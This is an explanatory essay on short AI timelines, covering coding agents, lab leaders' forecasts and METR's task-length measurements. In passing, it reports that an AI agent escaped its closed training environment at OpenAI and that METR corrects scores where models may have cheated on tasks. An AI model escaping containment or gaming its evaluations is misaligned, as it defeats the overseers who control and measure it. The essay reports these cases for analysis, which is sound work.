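# Short AI Timelines, Progress in Coding, and Whether Society Can Adapt in Time

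## The argument and its terms

Several heads of AI companies, along with some independent forecasters, expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. Their main evidence is how quickly AI has learned to write software. Many of them add that firms, workers, legislatures and the staff who defend computer networks take years or decades to adjust, so AI will advance faster than they can adapt. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. Some expect AI progress to slow down, and others expect AI to spread through the economy so gradually that everyone will have time to adjust.

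Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has written out most of the argument himself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he recalled that three years earlier AI could barely write a single line of code, whereas some of the strongest engineers he had met were now handing almost all their coding to it. If that growth continues, he reasoned, AI can be no more than a few years from beating humans at essentially everything. The "if" is his own. He called the continuation uncertain and allowed that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. (He also sells AI for programming, which is a reason to check his claims against other people's measurements.)

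### Coding agents, and why software came first

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions and finish tasks. On its own, such a model answers questions. A coding agent is a model with tools that let it open a program's files, change them, run the result, read the error message and try again, over many steps without a new instruction for each. For example, if a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice, an agent can search the code for the payment function, write a small test that reproduces the double charge, edit the function, and rerun the test until it passes.

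That last step largely explains why software came first. A computer can easily check a program, which makes programming a *verifiable* task. During training, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, run tests on each attempt, and adjust the model towards the attempts that passed. Because no person has to grade the attempts, this process can repeat millions of times. Feedback on a legal brief or a treatment plan comes from a person, months later, if at all. Programmers had also published a vast amount of code and long discussions of what went wrong with it, and AI developers, who are programmers themselves, wanted a coding tool.

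Most of the other limits on progress also don't apply to programming. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists factors that limit even a very intelligent agent: cells and animals that grow at a fixed speed, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits. Biological research faces all of these. A programmer, human or AI, usually has all the relevant code at hand and learns within seconds whether a change worked. People who doubt that other professions will follow programming tend to base their argument on this difference.

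### What a date refers to

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. Ideally it is a probability distribution, though most people give a single year in public. Someone who gives 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060 tells listeners far more than someone who just says "2035", because they also learn that she sees a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive after 2060 or never.

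The level of AI needs stating too, and forecasters use at least three terms for it.

*Powerful AI* is Amodei's term for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work together. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Amodei gave this definition in 2024, repeated it in 2026, and summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

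The term *transformative AI* comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since changed its name. In 2016 its then head, Holden Karnofsky, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. As the LessWrong entry *Transformative AI* points out, this defines the AI by its effects, whereas the other terms describe what the AI can do. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. Some writers use the term for anything on the scale of electricity, which is a much lower bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that nobody has made clear what change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would look like. An alternative definition, based on economically useful work, sets only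 a lower bound and doesn't specify which work counts.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the loosest of the three terms. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?*, an explainer, gives one concrete definition, which is AI that can do any economically productive task a human can, perhaps after a little training on the job. But some people have applied the label to Gato, a 2022 system, only because it handled many different tasks with a single model. Amodei dislikes the term and avoids it.

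Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, read the same test results and agree that by 2029 AI will do anything a person can do at a computer. Ana has AGI in mind, so she forecasts 2029. Ben has transformative AI in mind and forecasts 2045, because companies would first have to build factories, drug trials would have to finish and parliaments would have to amend licensing laws. The two agree about AI itself, though newspapers would report the sixteen-year gap as one between an optimist and a sceptic. In his 2024 essay, Amodei also separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects, for which he allows five to ten years after it arrives.

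### Capability, adoption, output and adaptation

Ben's extra sixteen years hide several different delays. Take a hospital whose managers have decided never to buy any AI.

Capability is what a model can do. A coding agent that can break into the old server holding a hospital's patient records can do so even if nobody at the hospital uses AI. Adoption is how widely people and organisations use a technology. In this hospital it is zero, and so is AI's effect on output, since AI has not helped the staff treat any more patients. Adoption can rise without increasing output. Another hospital might buy a system that drafts doctors' letters and still treat no more patients than before, because the doctors spend the time they save correcting the letters.

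Adaptation means the changes in skills, defences, rules and institutions that let a society live safely with a technology, whether or not it adopts that technology. A hospital that has not adopted AI still has to adapt a good deal, because criminals can set an AI agent to probe its network day and night at little cost. Its technicians have to install security fixes within days instead of months, separate the scanners from the network that carries email, and rehearse running a ward on paper.

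The hospital is imaginary, but similar attackers exist. In November 2026, an opinion article in the South African Daily Maverick reported that the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that AI agents assisted intrusions at several organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. The writer added that many of the weaknesses were familiar, but that attackers could now exploit them more cheaply and persistently. This evidence is second-hand and too thin to estimate the scale of such attacks, but it is enough to show that they happen.

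Slow adoption, a common reason for calm about AI, gives workers time to adjust but doesn't protect against attackers who adopt it themselves. If hospitals take fifteen years to take up AI, their secretaries and radiologists have about fifteen years to adjust to it as a colleague or competitor. Attackers don't have to wait for the hospitals. The delay may even make hospitals more vulnerable, since technicians who have never used a coding agent can't use one to find weak points before attackers do. It is also a mistake to treat adoption as adaptation. A hospital that connects an AI system to its records without changing any of its controls gives intruders another way in.

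Some readers mistake forecasts of AI capability for forecasts of adoption. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% probability that systems *capable of* automating virtually all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Concluding from this that offices will be empty requires a further claim about adoption.

### Cultural lag and future shock

The worry that institutions adapt more slowly than technology is a century old. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this "cultural lag" in 1922. He held that inventions tend to accumulate exponentially because each new one adds to the combinations that later inventors can try, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains. Laws, customs and institutions then have to readjust, usually late. By his estimate, American industry was injuring enough workers by 1850–70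 to justify laws that compensated them without a lawsuit, but the states did not generally have such laws until about 1915, a lag he put at half a century. His dates also show that the lag varied. Germany and Austria had acted in the 1880s, and once the American states began, around 1910, forty of them had a law in force within ten years.

Alvin Toffler extended the idea from institutions to individuals. In 1965 he coined "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. Ogburn had compared the speeds at which different parts of society change, whereas Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), compared the speed of change in the whole environment with the limited pace at which people can respond. He insisted that the rate of change matters apart from its direction. On that view, even a welcome change can do harm if it comes too fast.

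Objections to both ideas also apply to AI. Ted Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, finds it odd that Toffler wrote so much about technology when the upheavals of the 1960s had come from people. Adam Briggle and Carl Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object to the metaphor. They point out that culture sometimes leads and technology follows, and that the word "lag" suggests the slower part must always catch up, when people could choose to hold back the faster one.

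### The six premises

With these terms in hand, the modern argument comes to this:

1. AI's ability at software tasks grows exponentially and will go on doing so.
2. Test results carry over to real software work.
3. AI that codes speeds up AI research.
4. What happened in coding will happen in most intellectual work within a few years.
5. Firms, workers, defenders and governments adjust over years or decades.
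6. The harm done in the interval is serious and does not correct itself.

Therefore society will be unprepared, unless AI slows down or adaptation quickens.

The "unless" follows from arithmetic. Exponential growth means doubling at a constant interval. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, and a legislature needs *T* months from noticing a problem to having a rule in force, that length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T/d* in the meantime. If AI doubles every six months and the law takes three years, the factor is 64. Halving the time the law takes reduces the factor to 8, as does slowing AI to one doubling a year, because the factor depends only on the ratio of *T* to *d*. However, tasks 64 times as long are not 64 times as dangerous, and some rules stay useful as models improve. For example, requiring hospitals to keep an offline copy of their records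 helps against both weak and strong attackers.

People can test premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 now by measuring models, programmers, laboratories and institutions, except for the second half of premise 1, which concerns future growth. Premise 4 is a forecast. Amodei supports it with the observation that AI is improving at similar rates in biology, finance and physics, but only the next few years can settle it. Premise 6 mixes fact with judgement. Records can show how many operations a cyberattack delayed, but whether the total counts as serious, next to the good that the same models do, depends on one's values. "Does not correct itself" could mean that society never adapts, or that it adapts too late to prevent great harm. American states did eventually correct their accident laws, but only after some 300,000 men, on Ogburn's rough estimate, had died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

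Premise 5 can also be used against the argument, because institutions slow enough to be unprepared for AI may also be slow enough to keep it from transforming much. Amodei himself uses the premise both ways. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the slowness of Congress leaves the public exposed, while in the 2024 essay, the slowness of clinical trials and of people's habits holds back AI's benefits. People who rely on the premise have to reply that some effects do not need the institutions' cooperation. Attacks on the hospital are the clearest example. Job losses are a weaker one, because an employer has to adopt AI before replacing anyone with it.

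A critic can reject some premises without much weakening the rest. Premise 3 is the easiest to reject, because even if AI contributes nothing to AI research, human researchers with ever more computing power could still make premise 1 true, and the conclusion would hold with later dates. Without premise 4, the conclusion covers only programmers and everyone who depends on secure software, which still includes the hospital. Premise 2 is harder to reject on its own, because premises 3 and 4 both rely on it. AI research consists largely of real software work, so a model that did well only in tests would do little to speed it up, and premise 4 would lose its precedent.

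A person can accept every claim about AI in the argument and still reject premise 5 or premise 6, which greatly weakens the conclusion. She can expect AGI by 2029 without much alarm if she believes that governments and firms move quickly once the need is clear, as the American states did after 1910, or that whatever goes wrong before then will be small enough to repair.

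## What lab leaders have predicted and how it has turned out

Leaders of AI labs see new models months before anyone else, and they make money when others believe progress is fast. Since 2024 they have put dates on enough forecasts for outsiders to check a few. Some leaders talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field.

| Who and when | Milestone and date | Position in early December 2026 |
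|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026, possibly much later | Too loose to fail |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, but well behind on public evidence |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025, perhaps essentially all by March 2026 | Missed |
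| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), February 2026 | AI automates most office tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months | Open until August 2027 |
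| Jack Clark (Anthropic), May 2026 | AI builds its successor without humans: about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Open |
| Alexandr Wang (Meta), November 2026 | Superintelligence "is arriving" | No date to check |
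| Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence "has arrived" | No stated test |

### How the dates have moved

Anthropic's forecast became firmer when the company repeated it. In October 2024 Amodei wrote in an essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later Anthropic cited that essay in its recommendations to the White House's science office, but wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes Anthropic as the only AI company its author knew of with an official date.

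Amodei's predicted window has since moved later. In January 2026 he saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years, and a very strong chance within the next few. In June he thought it likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. Taken literally, the near end of the window moved from January 2027 to June 2027 between the two essays. He may be sincere, since anyone who is slightly too optimistic each time will produce the same drift. But a forecast of "a year or two" is hard to score unless it comes with a calendar date.

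Hassabis has really shortened his forecast. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. The sequence comes from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. The far end of his window has therefore come forward from about 2031 to late 2029. His definition is demanding, too: a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. (He may no longer run the laboratory. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him in August, although the Chinese report still called him chief executive in October.)

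OpenAI set itself targets for AI research instead of a date for AGI. The Information reported them in 2025 as a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the same deadlines to Altman. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had an automated research intern, on schedule. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both wrote this definition and measured whether its system met it. By its own figures, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The 2028 target is a good deal harder, because people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

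Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives probabilities. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. If no such model exists by then, he could fairly answer that he had allowed for up to a 40% chance of failure. But over several forecasts, readers can check his probabilities against the outcomes, which they can't do with Wang or Musk.

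Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, made his announcement on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians were still checking the proof. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported that on the same day Musk declared that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived.

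### Why they expect it soon

Amodei gives four reasons, starting with the *scaling laws*, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. Under these laws, AI gets predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He writes that every few months the public decides either that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough has changed everything, while the underlying improvement stays smooth. This is good evidence that the next model will be better than the last, but weaker evidence for when powerful AI will arrive, because nobody knows which score corresponds to powerful AI, and the curve continues only as long as companies can keep paying for more computing power.

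Amodei next uses the record in coding to argue that AI development has a feedback loop. AI writes much of the code at Anthropic, so it already speeds up work on its successors, and he thinks one generation may be able to build the next by itself in one to two years. Kavukcuoglu made a similar point to the Financial Times in November 2026, crediting Google's recent progress to AI that helps develop AI, though he added that human oversight would remain essential.

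His remaining reason is that he can see models Anthropic has not released. He writes that he can feel "the clock ticking down" when he looks at how the next few months of models are shaping up. Outsiders can't check this, but they would be wrong to ignore it. Still, what he sees covers only the next few months, and he had the same advantage in March 2025, when he made a failed prediction about code.

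In *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang recalls that in December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 began solving the hardest problems in a well-known American mathematics competition for school students. He concluded that intelligence was no longer what held AI back, because those problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. He saw the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He adds that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

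I would expect a biologist to object that know-how and experimentation are most of the job.

Wang's own account supports the objection, since AI needed about two more years after o3 to become good at coding and cybersecurity, where experiments are easy to run and a computer can check the result.

Hassabis draws some of his confidence from work in fields other than software. The Chinese report links his shorter forecast to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Isomorphic claims that its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier model, at predicting how a drug molecule binds to a protein in the hardest cases. The company planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, so the most important evidence, on whether patients get better, is still years away.

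### "90% of the code"

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all code within a year, by March 2026.

If Amodei meant that AI would be writing 90% of all the world's code by September 2025, he was clearly wrong, because even Google has not reached 90%. Google reported in October 2024 that AI generated a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed, and it has since reported half and then three quarters. If he meant only Anthropic, he came closer. Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that the prediction had not come true, but called the situation "somewhat complicated". By May 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported in Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems. That is still short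 of 90%, eight months after the deadline. But anyone who expected AI to be writing only a small part of the code at leading AI companies by 2026 was further off than Amodei.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much useful work it adds. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 useful lines a day. Now she writes 60 and an agent writes 540, so AI writes 90% of the code. If 500 of the agent's lines are trial scripts that she discards, she still ends the day with 100 useful lines. Counting only merged code, as Anthropic does, excludes most throwaway scripts but still includes code that is longer than necessary.

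Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to interpret the share of code written by AI. Fortune reported that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. If people write up to 20% of that, each engineer may be shipping as much as 1.6 times the human-written code she did before (8 × 0.2). So AI may have added a lot of code without replacing much of what people write. The extra code also doesn't necessarily speed up research. Redwood Research notes that in the autumn of 2025, when Claude probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, employees reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

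### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast is the most important of the failed or endangered ones, because so much of the argument for urgency rests on dates like it. It is also vague. Redwood Research made it testable by asking what AI as capable as Amodei describes would have to be able to do:

- run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now;
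- do virtually all the remote research work of a given company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- do the large majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

The author counts the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. He gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. He also thinks AI this powerful is more likely than not within ten years and that society is badly underprepared for it, so his doubts don't come from a general dislike of the idea.

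Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so he worked out what progress would have to look like. He took *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, and compressed its remaining events into 60% of the time. That gave these markers:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
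| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Beyond measuring this way | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

His main reason for doubt was the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish, as measured by METR, a non-profit research group. In late 2025 that trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours, at a 50% success rate, by the end of 2026. He considered several ways progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up AI research, but he expected a large effect only once AI had automated much more of the work. The trend could steepen, but it would have to do so almost immediately. There could be a breakthrough, but he thought ones big enough to change the trend came about once a decade. He had more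 sympathy for the simpler argument that AI could barely work as a coding agent 18 months earlier, so another 18 months at that pace might be enough.

The sceptic's forecast turned out to be months too slow. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a task length of at least 16 hours, which he had expected in December. He had guessed that tasks inside an AI company were about twice as hard as METR's, so 16 hours on METR's tasks would equal eight hours, or one working day, on the company's. That matches the March 2026 marker in the timeline he had considered far too fast, so for a while Anthropic's forecast looked more than 6% likely.

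By the autumn, though, the published evidence had fallen well short of the markers. In September, when AI was supposed to be finishing most jobs that take many months, OpenAI was describing an AI intern that did some tasks that take a few days, often with help. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, from late October, still describes AI that builds its own successors as something that doesn't yet exist. A laboratory may have a much stronger model that it hasn't announced. If the Riemann proof holds up, AI will have met one part of Amodei's definition, proving unsolved theorems, but that would be little evidence that it can run a laboratory or an accounts department.

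As of early December 2026, the forecast could still come true, but only after an extraordinary few months. Its failure alone wouldn't prove much. Redwood's author assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of around 50%, while his own estimate is 6%. A miss should therefore shift the odds between the two views by a factor of about 1.9 in his favour (94 divided by 50), and a success would shift them by a factor of about 8 towards Anthropic's (50 divided by 6).

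### Are the forecasts marketing?

A company that sells AI benefits when people believe AI will soon do almost everything, and the timing of some of Anthropic's statements is awkward. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale documents on 1 June 2026. It published its account of how fast Claude was taking over its coding that same week, and Amodei published his essay on policy later that month. The company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. In a video for investors released on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* lists the terms of the offer: 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58–64 billion. Existing shareholders were selling under 3% of the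 shares, so nearly all the money would go to the company, and the founders would keep 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Short timelines are also part of what investors were buying. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, identifies the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. That fits the marketing charge, because the company's warnings are strongest where they do its business the least harm.

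The risk section takes up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is weak evidence either way, because companies that go public routinely list every risk their lawyers can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. The filing also says that Anthropic does not expect its revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This is more telling, because a sales pitch would have left it out.

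Some of what the leaders have said and done is harder to explain as salesmanship. In June Amodei asked for compulsory outside tests of the largest models and a government power to block their release. These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, though large companies often cope with regulation better than small ones. In September he called exponential growth a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down. That month OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is stronger evidence against the salesmanship explanation than their 30 November proposal for shared limits on superintelligence,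 in which they named no first limit, inspector or penalty.

Wang's warning is open to the same complaint. Common Dreams reported that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian largely agreed with it but pointed out that Wang never offered to slow Meta down. Wang replied the next day that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also said that AI agents advanced more slowly than he expected, a surprising admission given that he is spending heavily on them and wants to excite investors. In a late November post described in Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning."

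People who leave a company have less reason to promote it. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned in September, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and added that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", as The State of AI reported.

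Resignations like these are good evidence that many people inside the laboratories believe what their leaders say about speed, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found or join an AI company, where they work with others who expect the same. That would push forecasts towards early dates even if nobody had a financial interest in them. Amodei's forecast about code and Musk's about 2025 were both too early, while OpenAI says its intern arrived on time. It is therefore sensible to discount the leaders' dates even without evidence that anyone lied. Redwood's author, who shares their worries, discounted the dates heavily and still expected powerful AI within about ten years.

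## How long a coding task AI can complete

METR, the non-profit whose trend Redwood Research used to test Anthropic's forecast, measures AI's progress in programming independently of the laboratories. It runs the main companies' models on the same tasks and publishes a *time horizon* for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The companies let METR use their models for free, but METR takes no payment for the work. Its chart of time horizons is the main evidence for premise 1, that AI's ability at software tasks continues to grow exponentially.

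METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a model's "time horizon" measure how hard a task is, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The name misleads many people, because a model with a two-hour time horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

### Tasks, testers and runs

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and by January 2026 it had expanded the task set to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, praises the tasks but thinks the chart "hardly makes sense". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he describes one of the longest tasks. The model has to write code that processes payments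 and catches duplicates, even when the two records of a payment have different currencies and time zones. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts needed 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

To measure how long its tasks take humans, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, most of whom attended leading universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two testers finish a task in two hours and eight hours, its length is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

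The testers start each task with no prior context. Someone who had maintained a payment system for years would probably finish a task on it much faster than they would. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, and runs it six times on every task, with limits on time and on how much text it may produce. A program scores each run. METR's staff also review runs in which the model may have cheated and correct the scores if necessary.

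### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR summarises this decline with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the model's results across the whole set of tasks.

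On the older set of 170 tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long and 80% of the time on tasks 27 minutes long. The slope β follows from these two values. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. This simplifies to β × 3.42 = 1.386, so β is about 0.41. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour task.

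So a model with a time horizon of almost five hours fails more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour. For 95% success, the same curve allows only tasks of about two minutes. (METR doesn't publish horizons for very high reliability. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.)

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer with good tests can hand over a five-hour job, spend ten minutes checking the result, and do the job herself if the agent failed. On average, she still saves a lot of time. A company that lets an agent change its payment system overnight without review would find even an 80% success rate useless.

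Retrying a task helps less than the success rates suggest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts can help only with the tasks that had mixed results. Even with a perfect way to check each attempt, the programmer would probably have to do about a third of the tasks herself.

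### The series so far

METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it enlarged the task set in January. The table gives some of those estimates, the figure for Opus 4.6 that Ajeya Cotra of METR quotes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
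| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 h | |

The January values are slightly too high for recent models. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following a few results too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is little more than a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

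The doubling time is less settled, because METR's estimate depends on the starting year. It is 196 days, or about seven months, from 2019 onwards, 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A rough check using the table supports the middle figure. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is 8.1 doublings in three years, or one about every four and a half months.

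The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time since 2023, which was 165 days on the older set and 131 days on the newer one. The new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in difficulty.

### From a doubling time to a date

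In March 2026, Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 16 hours. For this time horizon to reach a working month of 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, it would have to double 3.4 times (log₂ 10.4). That would take about 10 months if it doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven.

Anyone who needs 80% reliability has to wait longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours, which leaves the same target two further doublings away.

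| Doubling time | A working month at 50% | A working month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | around January 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | around May 2029 |

These dates are for month-long versions of METR's tasks, and an AI that can complete those might still be unable to do a month of somebody's job. The dates also assume that Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was 40 hours. If he is right, the dates for 50% are earlier by more than one doubling time.

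By early December 2026, the three rates imply 50% horizons of roughly 126, 72 and 38 hours. METR can't distinguish even these widely spaced values with a set whose longest task takes about 30 hours. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest evidence and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks in the update and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

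So far, people who extrapolated at the slow rate have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best model would have a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Redwood's forecast, which put 16 hours only in December, was too cautious in the same way. Four months of growth from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes would give about 8, 11 or 14 hours at the three rates, and Mythos Preview exceeded all of these.

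### Few long tasks, and a lot of guesswork

That last comparison is less impressive because METR can't measure such long horizons well. A precise measurement requires both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the set nearly saturated, and METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

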